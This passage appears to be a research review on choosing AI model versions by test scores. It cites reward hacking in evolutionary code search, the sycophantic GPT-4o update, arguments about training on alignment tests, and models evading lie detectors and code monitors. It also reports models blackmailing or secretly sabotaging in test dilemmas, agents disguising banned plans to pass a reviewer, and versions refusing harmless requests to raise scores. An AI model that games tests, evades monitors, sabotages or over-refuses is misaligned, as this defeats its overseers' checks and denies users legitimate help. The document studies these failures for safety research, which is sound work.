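A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch to a structured format, which sounds like routine tidying. Any edit that disables the check earns full marks, even an accidental one, so the model's intent doesn't affect selection. An automatic rule that kept the top scorer would have chosen version 114, but the developers caught the problem because they could read the code change.

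They also report that such cases were more common when agents could see the checking code, though they give no rates. Hiding the code did not prevent this case, because the check depended on markers in a part of the program that the agent could edit.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

People made the final choice to select the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which exploited the criterion without any flaw in the scoring software. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. Teams test many small changes to the training process separately, then combine them into a single model. In reinforcement learning, the rating of a response is a weighted combination of signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and popular with users.

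The April candidate combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably favoured agreeable answers. Adding a signal to a weighted sum reduces the existing signals' share, even if nobody intends that.

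The candidate then went through four kinds of review:

- **Automatic tests** of abilities such as mathematics and coding, and of behaviour, generally looked good.
- **Safety tests** could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Tests for hallucination and deception mainly tracked progress.
- **Expert testers** talked to the model at length. Some were concerned about its tone and style, but none named sycophancy as the problem.
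- **A/B tests** compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update on the testers' impressions alone, and launched it because the user results were positive. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

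Choosing between two versions is weak selection, because the better one is expected to score only 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. By the formula above, that choice alone could not have changed sycophancy much. The trait probably came mostly from training, and the final choice failed to remove it because it relied on much the same evidence. Thumbs ratings were part of both the training reward and the A/B tests, so training the model to win approval also helped it do well in the tests. Both also measured immediate reactions, and OpenAI said in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

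The testers' impressions were the only evidence with a different source of error, and OpenAI later wrote that it should have paid them more attention. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems, including deception and personality, block a launch even when A/B tests look good. This made acceptable behaviour a requirement for launch rather than one factor in ranking versions. OpenAI published no figures for how much more sycophantic the model had become or how much each change contributed, so its explanation of the cause is plausible but unproven, and it comes from the company responsible.

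### New ideas, tuning and fitting the test

A rising score can reflect a new idea, better settings for an old one, or a closer fit to the test. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these apart by recording every program in 121 searches. In each search, a language model rewrote programs for 100 iterations. The study covered four search systems, five language models and 16 tasks. Six tasks were mathematical problems, such as packing circles into a square, and ten came from AtCoder programming contests.

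A language model sorted each edit into one or more of nine types, and a person who independently labelled 200 of the edits mostly agreed with it. The most common type was tuning, which changes numbers in the program but not its method. Other edits were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were 3.6 times as high for edits that added or removed an outside software library, and about 1.6 times as high for edits that made the program faster or replaced a central part of the method.

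In a typical search, about 30% of the lines added to a program were identical to lines deleted from an ancestor, usually about five iterations earlier. One search for well-spaced points in a triangle repeatedly removed the same number and added it back.

To find out how much tuning alone could achieve, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of a search, fixed their structure, and used a standard optimizer to try 24 combinations of settings. In 13 of 15 comparisons on the mathematical tasks, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole search. In one case the search had reached 0.521 and the tuned program reached 0.886. The later iterations in these searches therefore added little that this brief tuning could not. The earlier ones may have added more, because the tuned programs already contained whatever the search had found by then.

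Tuning produces real gains on a mathematical problem, where a better packing is better however the program found it. On the contest tasks, however, the search scored programs on public tests, while AtCoder judges entries on private ones. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 search results on the private tests, two of the four systems had got worse on at least 30% of their problems while their public scores rose. On one problem, OpenEvolve's private result improved by 1,606 rating points and ShinkaEvolve's fell by 1,610. So few runs are weak evidence about which system is better, but they confirm the need for a held-out test.

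Selection may also get credit for results the language model could produce without it. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) found that asking a model for many independent solutions often works as well as an evolutionary search while processing a fraction of the text.

### Making a criterion harder to exploit

#### Hidden checks

Hiding a check prevents authors from writing versions to fit it, but selection can still find a way past it by trial and error if something distinguishes the test from normal operation. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Wilke and colleagues with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves. The researchers wanted to prevent mutations that sped up copying, so they tested each mutant in isolation and discarded it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the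 programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the inputs used in the test. The programs had no language and no knowledge of the experiment. Mutants that happened to behave differently under test were the ones that survived. The same could happen with alignment tests, which are meant to distinguish systems that pursue the intended goals from systems that do not.

#### Several unlike measures

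A second measure helps most when it fails in different circumstances from the first. Dharna and colleagues describe how Bird and Layzell tried in 2002 to evolve a circuit that produces a steady 25 kHz signal without capacitors. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score based on two-millisecond readings, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency was fluctuating rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that used the tracks on the board as an antenna and amplified signals from nearby computers.

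Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies, but leave the method to future work. The benefit of a plain average depends on how similar the errors are. If $k$ measures have the same error variance and every pair of errors has correlation $r$, averaging leaves this share of the variance:

$$\frac{1}{k} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right) r$$

Averaging four measures with unrelated errors leaves 25% of the error variance of a single measure. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging four measures leaves 70%. Two measures with unrelated errors leave 50%, so three more user surveys would have improved the evaluation of GPT-4o less than one test of a different kind.

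Selecting on the average score can also let a version win by exploiting one test. A loophole worth 30 points on one of four tests adds 7.5 points to the average, which may be enough. Requiring a minimum score on every test prevents this, but it also rejects some good versions by chance. If good versions have a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent tests, the developer will reject about 40% of them.

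The Google researchers recommend recording some measures that are not part of the score. They would run a short search first, find out why those measures lag behind the score, fix the test, and only then run a longer search.

#### Reading the candidates

Someone can also inspect what a version does instead of relying on its score. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Vesper, a search system in which a separate AI agent reads the code of each candidate that passes the evaluation. If the agent concludes that the code exploits the test, the candidate can't become a parent. Checking before parents are chosen is important because a single cheating candidate with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread through the population. But the agent's verdict becomes part of the selection criterion, so a candidate that misleads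 the agent can still become a parent.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes an AI critic that looks for known loopholes before a search begins. The critic caught many common loopholes, but new ones still appeared regularly. In one case, the system created its own type of list and redefined "length" for it. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and found similar exploits. Some of their checks tested a condition, such as a function being positive everywhere, only at selected points, and the system exploited the gaps between those points.

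#### Changing the test

A developer who finds a loophole can close it and search again. The Google researchers also used AlphaEvolve to find jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safety training. In early runs, it sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the server, because the score counted a missing answer as a success. Counting missing answers as failures largely solved the problem. In Rainbow Teaming, a similar project, the search found prompts that made the safety classifier label harmless answers unsafe. According to Dharna and colleagues, a judge that compared two answers was harder to exploit than one that scored each answer.

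Each repair fixes only a loophole that somebody has noticed, and the developer must then rescore old versions. The developer can automate the repairs by letting the evaluator evolve, as in the Red Queen Gödel Machine. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that the evaluator and the system can then settle on the same mistakes while the score still looks good. It concludes that such a process still needs preference data from people, which takes longer to collect than new versions take to produce.

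## Rejecting versions that fail an alignment test, compared with training on the test

A developer who has an alignment test can build it into training, so that the training program penalizes a version for failing. Or the developer can keep the test out of training, run it on each finished version and discard the ones that fail. Either way, only versions that pass remain, so it is tempting to see discarding as a gentler form of training on the test. Matt MacDermott argued in 2025 that the two are different in kind. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), an overview of the question, summarizes his argument. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.)

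### MacDermott's example

In the example, a developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned version, meaning one that pursues the goals its developer intended. Only 10% of the ideas work. This figure is the base rate, the share of versions that have a property before any test. The developer also has a good but imperfect test, which 90% of aligned versions pass and 90% of misaligned versions fail. The developer picks an idea at random, trains a version and tests it, and if it fails, discards it and tries another idea. Out of 1,000 such versions, the expected results are:

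| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Misaligned | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Half of the 180 versions that pass are aligned, so testing raises the chance that the released version is aligned from 10% to 50%. Since 18% of versions pass, the developer has to train about 5.6 versions on average to get one that passes.

Now suppose the developer trains on the test instead. MacDermott assumes that any misaligned version that fails the test has a near neighbour, with only slightly different weights, that is just as misaligned but passes. Gradient descent moves the weights a little at a time, so it will probably reach that neighbour before it reaches an aligned version. Almost every version then passes, and the share of aligned ones stays near 10%. This 10% figure rests on a judgment about what training would probably do, whereas the 50% figure for discarding versions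 that fail follows from the assumptions by arithmetic.

MacDermott compares this to trying to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Stopping strangers and asking them to translate a sentence works fairly well. Advertising the sentence and the prize on a poster doesn't, because anyone can look up the translation. Goodhart's law applies to the poster but not to stopping strangers, because they had no reason to prepare.

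### The base rate and the quality of the test

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a pass indicates that a version is aligned. It is the chance that an aligned version passes divided by the chance that a misaligned one does, here 90/10, or 9. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds of alignment by this ratio, so odds of 1 to 9 become 9 to 9, or even. The next table gives the chance that a version that has passed is aligned.

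| Base rate | Likelihood ratio 2 | Likelihood ratio 9 | Likelihood ratio 81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 8% | 45% |
| 10% | 18% | 50% | 90% |
| 50% | 67% | 90% | 99% |

MacDermott concedes that discarding versions that fail achieves little if aligned versions are very rare and the test is poor. If 1% of versions are aligned, and aligned versions are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, about 98% of the versions that pass are misaligned.

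Developers can't easily tell where they fall in this table. To measure the likelihood ratio, they would need versions they already knew to be aligned or misaligned. Researchers can make misaligned versions on purpose, but a test that catches those may still miss misalignment that arises by accident.

### When ideas fail for the same reason

The example assumes that each idea independently has a 10% chance of success. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a published reply to MacDermott, calls this assumption of independence very unrealistic. Successive training runs often differ in only a few settings, and the people who think of new approaches belong to one community and learn from each other. If that community has misunderstood the problem, all of its ideas may fail.

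Suppose there is an equal chance that 20% of the ideas work or that none do, so the average is still 10%. If 20% work, 26% of versions pass the test and 69% of those are aligned. If none work, 10% of versions still pass, all of them misaligned. A developer who keeps trying until something passes will get a version in both cases, so the chance that it is aligned is halfway between 69% and zero, or about 35%.

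The chance is lower than 50% because the developer keeps trying versions after failures. If the first version passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned, but each failure makes it more likely that none of the ideas work.

| First version to pass | 1st | 5th | 10th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is aligned | 50% | 38% | 21% | 4% |

A developer who releases the first version and one who releases the twentieth can both show an overseer the same passing result, so the overseer must know how many versions each developer discarded to see how different the two cases are.

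Setting a limit in advance helps, but it often leaves the developer with nothing to release. If the developer gives up after three failures, a version that passes has a 48% chance of being aligned, but 57% of the time no version passes.

### When developers learn from failures

As MacDermott acknowledges, most developers use the scores of earlier versions to decide what to try next, rather than choosing at random. He thinks choosing versions by a test still involves enough plain trial and error for the comparison to hold, and that in practice developers overfit much less to a test they use only for choosing than to one they train on.

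The effect depends on what the developer changes after a failure. Suppose the developer patches each failed version once before giving up on it, and half of these patches make the version pass without changing its goals. An aligned version now passes 95% of the time and a misaligned one 55%. The likelihood ratio drops from 9 to 1.7, and the chance that the released version is aligned from 50% to 16%. Even though the test was not used in training, the patches weaken it in the way MacDermott expects gradient descent to.

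The reply to MacDermott recommends using failures to identify and drop bad training ideas over blind resampling. Developers could do this on runs they never intend to release. In the example where the ideas may all be useless, ten failures in a row lower the chance that any of them work from 50% to 12%, which is a good reason to write a new list of ideas.

#### A simulation of repeated testing

When each version inherits from versions that passed, mistakes in the test can build up over generations. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studied this with a population of simulated models, each holding a fixed number of "beliefs". Each belief has a true value, which is negative if the belief is harmful, and a signal, which is how good the belief looks on the test. Eicher calls a harmful belief deceptive if it looks good on the test. Models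 whose beliefs have better signals leave more copies in the next generation.

In the simplest setup, value and signal follow a joint normal distribution centred on zero, with correlation $\rho$. The share of deceptive beliefs before selection is then

$$R = \frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin(\rho)}{2\pi}$$

This gives 25% when the test is unrelated to true value, about 10% when the correlation is 0.8, and zero when the correlation is perfect. Because half of all beliefs look good, about one in five good-looking beliefs is harmful even at a correlation of 0.8.

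Eicher then drew the beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, about 32% of the final population's beliefs were deceptive. The real increase is probably smaller, because some beliefs from the other clusters are also harmful and look good. Much of the result also follows from Eicher's choice to give the deceptive and benign clusters the same average signal. The test could barely distinguish the two, so selection favoured both over the neutral beliefs.

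Random changes to inherited beliefs gave selection more variation to act on. Under the strongest selection in that experiment, the average test score ended at 0.96, compared with 0.70 without them. But the models' true value was slightly lower than under weak selection.

Eicher tried several remedies:

- **A better evaluator.** Gradually improving the link between signal and true value lowered the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores fell too.
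- **Changing questions.** Updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the models' true value when Eicher did nothing else.
- **Both together, with random changes to beliefs.** This lowered the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value, with no significant change in test scores.

Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so it is unclear whether the combination needs all three. The simulation used no real AI system, and it treats beliefs as independent items whose values mostly stay fixed. It illustrates how repeated testing can favour deception, but its percentages cannot be used to estimate what would happen with real models.

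### Adding a second test

A second test as good as MacDermott's would raise the likelihood ratio from 9 to 81 if the two tests' errors were independent. A version that passed both would then have a 90% chance of being aligned. Only 9% of versions would pass both, so the developer would have to train about 11 on average to get one that passed, instead of 5.6.

The second test adds nothing if every misaligned version that passes one test also passes the other. If half of them do, the chance is 64%.

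*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* applies the same reasoning to the choice between training and checking. It suggests training on some tests and keeping back others whose mistakes have little in common with those of the training tests. For example, a developer could train against a fixed probe of the model's internal activity, then build a new probe to check the finished model. The researcher Neel Nanda, whom the overview cites, thinks a new probe would probably still work after such training. He worries more about rebuilding the probe every hundred training steps, which would probably make the training more effective but seems likely to produce a model that probes can't easily read.

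Excluding a test from training doesn't guarantee that it will keep working. In experiments with one small model, *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* found that training against one detector of misbehaviour sometimes weakened another.

### The case for training on the test

The reply to MacDermott accepts that training on a test usually makes it a worse test. Its objection is that training can also produce more aligned versions in the first place. It writes Bayes' rule with the training method included:

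$$o(A \mid T, \text{training}) = \frac{P(T \mid A, \text{training})}{P(T \mid \neg A, \text{training})} \times o(A \mid \text{training})$$

Here $A$ means that the version is aligned, $\neg A$ that it isn't, $T$ that it passes the test, and $o$ stands for odds. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, and the last term is the base rate expressed as odds. The training method affects both, and the odds that a passing version is aligned depend only on their product.

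MacDermott's developer has a 50% chance by keeping the test out of training. The table shows how much the base rate would have to rise for a developer who trains on the test to match that chance.

| Likelihood ratio after training on the test | 9 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate needed for a 50% chance | 10% | 25% | 40% | 50% |

In the last column, every version passes, so the test can no longer distinguish aligned versions from misaligned ones. Even so, if half of the versions turn out aligned, the developer is no worse off than if it had discarded the versions that failed.

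#### Why training might raise the base rate

The reply's main argument for training on the test is that a model may be too weak early in training to fake a good answer, so a penalty for failing could push it towards better goals. If those goals persist as the model becomes more capable, the finished version will be aligned, even though by then it could easily fake good answers. A developer who saves the test for the end applies it when the model is best able to deceive. The reply compares the test to tests of people's values that work on children but often fail with adults.

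The reply also questions how much can be concluded from passing and failing versions being close together. A one-unit penalty for failing will change little if the rest of the training objective already scores misaligned versions that fail ten units higher than misaligned versions that pass. If the rest of the objective scores both equally, the same penalty could lead versions to pass without becoming aligned, as MacDermott fears.

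Some tests would lower the share of aligned versions among those that pass. If a developer rewards models for confessing few mistakes, a mostly honest model that admits its errors may do worse than one that never admits any. In the worst case, misaligned versions are more likely to pass than aligned ones, and discarding the failures leaves the developer worse off than releasing the first version without a test.

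#### The cost of discarding

In MacDermott's example, a developer who can afford three training runs has only a 45% chance that at least one passes. According to the reply, if each run cost $10 billion, an organization probably wouldn't throw away more than a few. A developer with money for one run may release the result even if it fails. The test then has no effect on the release, and only the base rate matters.

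The formula is standard probability, so the disagreement is about which of its two terms changes more. A developer who has trained on a test can't settle this with that test, because aligned and misaligned versions may now both pass. The developer could detect an improvement in the base rate only with a test not used in training.

### Experiments on training with test-like cases

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind, made at Anthropic. The test placed a model in fictional dilemmas where it could advance its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases. The researchers generated many similar dilemmas, kept about 10,000 records in which the model behaved well, and trained it on those.

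| Training data | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 3% |
| About three times as much of the data with reasoning | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | about 1% |

Training on similar dilemmas nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the test but did not reduce it on separate automated audits. A good score on the test was therefore weaker evidence that the model would behave well elsewhere, which is roughly what we would expect from MacDermott's argument.

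In the advice data, a user rather than the AI faces the dilemma, and the assistant explains what to do and why. Only 3 million tokens (words or word fragments) of this material improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of similar dilemmas, and the resulting model also did better on the audits. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The misbehaviour rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

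Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, cutting the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in another experiment. These results suggest that, besides discarding versions or training on the test, a developer can try to raise the base rate by training on material that doesn't resemble the test, so that the test remains useful for checking the result.

The evidence comes from one company, mostly from two sizes of model and a few test scenarios. The main experiments trained the model to imitate good answers instead of penalizing it for bad ones, although Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same dilemmas. Among released models, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were trained on dilemmas similar to those in the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never used blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than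 Opus 4.5 in very different situations. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

New scenarios also exposed failures in later models. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put models in charge of a fictional experiment that the models objected to on ethical grounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered without permission in 13 of 20, though it always told the team. Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and adjusted the scenario to provoke them in some of the models, so these figures don't measure how often such failures would happen in ordinary use. But the results show that models can pass the old blackmail test and still have problems it doesn't detect.

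#### Tests that are hard to fool

MacDermott's prediction about training depends on the test being easy to fool, but some tests are hard to fool. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes experiments by the research organization FAR with lie detectors that read a model's internal activity. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, training against it produced models that evaded it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, the models lied less than 25% of the time. Limiting how far training could move the model from its honest starting point had a similar benefit.

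In an Anthropic experiment, researchers rewarded a Claude model for hiding flaws in code from automated monitors. Reasoning helped the model get past a monitor that saw only the code and another that also saw the reasoning, but it didn't help when the model faced both at once. The overview treats such results as tentative support for training on strong and varied tests, while keeping some tests out of training to check the outcome.

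### Selecting outputs instead of versions

Developers also select among the answers of a single model. The model writes several answers to each question, and the developer uses a score to pick one, then trains the model on the chosen answers. Unlike MacDermott's procedure, this one discards no versions, and it ends in training.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested several methods of this type that reward consistency, for example by choosing the answer the model is most confident in. They used 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. Some exploited flaws in scoring (reward hacking), and others were sycophantic.

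Africa and Mani first prove that selection changes misalignment only if misalignment is related to the score, as with unmeasured traits of versions. If higher-scoring answers are more often misaligned, picking the highest-scoring of $k$ answers increases misalignment, and a larger $k$ never makes the increase smaller.

In most of Africa and Mani's measurements, the rate of misalignment differed by less than 10 percentage points between low-scoring and high-scoring answers, so choosing among answers made little difference. In one set of runs, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to reward hack, using a single answer with no selection reduced reward hacking about as much as, or more than, choosing among up to 16. With two of the methods, the reductions without selection were 22 and 17 points. They conclude that the reductions came mainly from training on the model's own answers, regardless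 of which ones the score picked.

Sycophancy was an exception. Training on unselected answers hardly changed it, but choosing the most confident answers raised it by 4.2 points, possibly because sycophantic answers consistently praise and agree, which a preference for consistency would favour. The evidence is weaker here, since the difference from training on unselected answers was statistically significant for only one method.

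These results show what to expect from a score that is nearly unrelated to alignment. Confidence and consistency are not alignment tests, so the results don't show that using a good alignment test to reject versions would achieve little. The models' faults were also artificial, and none of the models was built to deceive its overseers in pursuit of a hidden goal.

### What repeated rejection does to a test

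Discarding a version does not change how an independently trained version will respond to the test. In MacDermott's example, the likelihood ratio for the next version is still 9 after a hundred rejections, although by then the developer may have good reason to doubt the base rate.

Half of the versions that passed are misaligned, and if those versions always pass, repeating the test won't separate them from the aligned ones. If passing is partly luck, a repeat can help, depending on which versions are retested. When chance errors are independent, requiring every version to pass twice raises the chance that an accepted version is aligned from 50% to 90%. Giving a second attempt only to versions that failed lowers that chance to 37%.

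Rejection does make a test less reliable when failures guide the design of later versions, because the developer may gradually learn what makes a version pass. An overseer who is shown a passing result therefore needs the full list of failures and a record of what the developer changed after each one.

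## When AI systems propose and choose the versions

AI agents can now do most of the work of developing the next version after one fails. An agent reads the earlier results, writes the code for a new training run, launches it, reads the score and decides what to try next. These agents change a model's weights, using any training method they can program, whereas the agents that rewrite their own code changed only prompts, tools and programs.

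AI systems run the same loop as people do, but much faster. In the main study below, five agents tried about 150 training methods for a typical problem in at most 48 hours. A person approving each method would have had at most about 19 minutes for each, even working day and night.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents built from Claude Opus 4.8 that tried to make other models safer. The work, which came from an Anthropic research programme, covered ten alignment failures in open models with about 2 to 7 billion weights.

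For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five researcher agents then worked in parallel, each repeating these steps:

1. Read the survey and the other agents' results, search the web, and choose a method.
2. Write a short paper that explains the method, before any result exists.
3. Submit the code to a monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, which rejects methods that use test data or imitate a stronger model. A second monitor rejects code that doesn't match the paper.
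4. Train the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip.
5. Send the new version to a separate evaluator, which returns only scores.
6. Post the scores and code for the other agents, and start again.

The selection criterion combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the new version had closed:

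$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}$$

It then took the geometric mean, which multiplies the $n$ results together and takes the $n$th root. A version that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of 20%. A version that gains nothing on even one benchmark scores zero, so exploiting a single test does little to raise the score.

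| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best version |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows is false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
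| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the given source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For example, the agent's winning method for reducing deception trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. A model trained only on that might learn to contradict whatever the user adds, so the agent also made pairs of examples that differed only in whether a planted statement was true. The model had to correct the false statement and carry on from the true one.

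Each version also had to pass tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. It failed only if its 95% interval on one of them lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a version could lose about 11 points and still pass. Instruction-following fell in all ten winning versions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but a drop in all ten probably isn't. The safety gains therefore seem to have come with worse instruction-following, which the tests were too coarse to detect.

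#### Checks outside the criterion

The agents never saw the held-out benchmark for their failure. For power seeking, this benchmark was a set of new text-adventure games, and for prompt injection, it was a setting where the model used tools. The version that led the agents' ranking beat the original model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures.

Chen and colleagues then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods, so they needed another test for the final result. They used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model generates a scenario, runs a conversation of one, three or five turns with the model under test, and rates that model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The chosen versions did better than the originals on almost every failure and conversation length. The training methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

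For two failures, they audited versions from different places in the agents' ranking. Lower ratings are safer.

| Version | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement on the audit came between the bottom and the middle. Above that, the agents' benchmark scores kept rising, but their audit results hardly changed. With four versions per failure, this is only a hint that the last part of the search was fitting the benchmarks or selecting versions that scored well by luck.

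#### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people for ideas. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. They proposed 30 training methods for seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours for each, and Chen's team implemented and tested the methods.

The agents' best version beat the best human idea on all seven failures, taking 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On jailbreaks, it closed 67% of the gap, compared with 10% for the best human idea. On sycophancy, the figures were 26% and 12%. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so running five for 6.4 hours costs about $130, not counting the graphics chips. The study paid people $150 an hour, so an idea that takes a person eight hours costs $1,200.

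The agents could have won by having more tries, even if their ideas were no better on average. For each failure, the human researchers had between one and seven ideas and the agents had roughly 150. The best of 150 equally good candidates should score about 2.6 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for the best of five. The human researchers also could not revise a method after seeing its score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that part of the agents' lead is luck, and they don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

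#### Starting ideas and the number of benchmarks

In another experiment, 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 in which agents chose their own direction reached similar scores. Giving five agents five different human ideas for stopping jailbreaks didn't help either. Their methods were more varied at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 attempts. Agents tended to settle on one approach, so a developer who runs more of them may not get more variety. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique.

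All the agents had read the human research literature before they started, so the experiment tests only whether one more human suggestion helps.

The number of benchmarks mattered far more. When agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark, their best version closed 71% of the gap on it. The same version closed 2% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and got worse on a third, at −12%. Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark also improved on their own, but on average their winning versions did no better than the original model on the other tests.

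Refusing more requests, including harmless ones, was an easy way to improve on a single benchmark. On one jailbreak benchmark, versions rejected for refusing too much closed 95% of the gap, compared with 43% for the versions that passed.

The same shortcut appeared when twelve agents spent a week reducing ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, as measured by Petri audits. The best version that met all the limits scored 21.6 out of 100. A rejected version scored 48.0, but it refused too many harmless requests, as did 69 of the 73 rejected versions. In a second run, on a 72-billion-parameter model, the winner met the limit on refusals by 0.001 points on a ten-point scale, a margin much smaller than the measurement error.

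#### Training a stronger model

In most of these experiments, a strong model improved much weaker ones. Developers may soon want a model to improve one more capable than itself, because an agent can be no more advanced than the models that already exist. Chen and colleagues tested this by having Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result closed 65% of the gap in the Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

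The two figures are less comparable than they look, because the 65% is the best of many scores on the audit the agent was trying to improve, and that audit covered only ten failures.

#### Cheating by the agents

A monitor read the agents' records after each run and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method and hoped for a better score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", which is a fair description of the winner's curse. In other cases, agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data or disguised a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. One lucky resubmission reached the top three in its ranking, but none of the cheating attempts became a reported result.

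The true rate may be higher than 2.4%, because the count includes only what the monitor found. Chen and colleagues also point out that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The study is good evidence that agents can reduce failures that people already know how to measure, if the criterion includes several different benchmarks. It did not test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks. It also did not test failures that have no benchmark, or those that appear only after an agent has worked for days. Slow failures are a particular problem for this method because it depends on hundreds of half-hour runs. Chen and colleagues expect alignment research of that kind to advance more slowly than capabilities research, where results are easier to measure.

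### ASI-Evolve, a search for capability

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar loop to improve how language models are built and trained. One agent proposes a program, another component runs it, and a third turns the logs into a short report for later rounds. The system starts with a library of human knowledge, which for one task held about 150 entries from 100 papers.

That task was to design a form of attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others, that needs less computation. Over 1,773 rounds, the system tested designs in very small models and retested promising ones in models 17 times larger. In the larger models, 105 designs beat DeltaNet, the human design the system started from. Xu and colleagues trained five of them at 1.3 billion parameters. The best raised average accuracy over all the tests from 51.0% to 52.0%, while Mamba2, a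 recent human design, reached 51.4%.

Most of that gain was on the benchmarks used in the search, where the best design led DeltaNet by 1.5 points, compared with 0.25 points on six other benchmarks. One of the five designs no longer beat DeltaNet on the search benchmarks at this size, although it had passed both earlier rounds.

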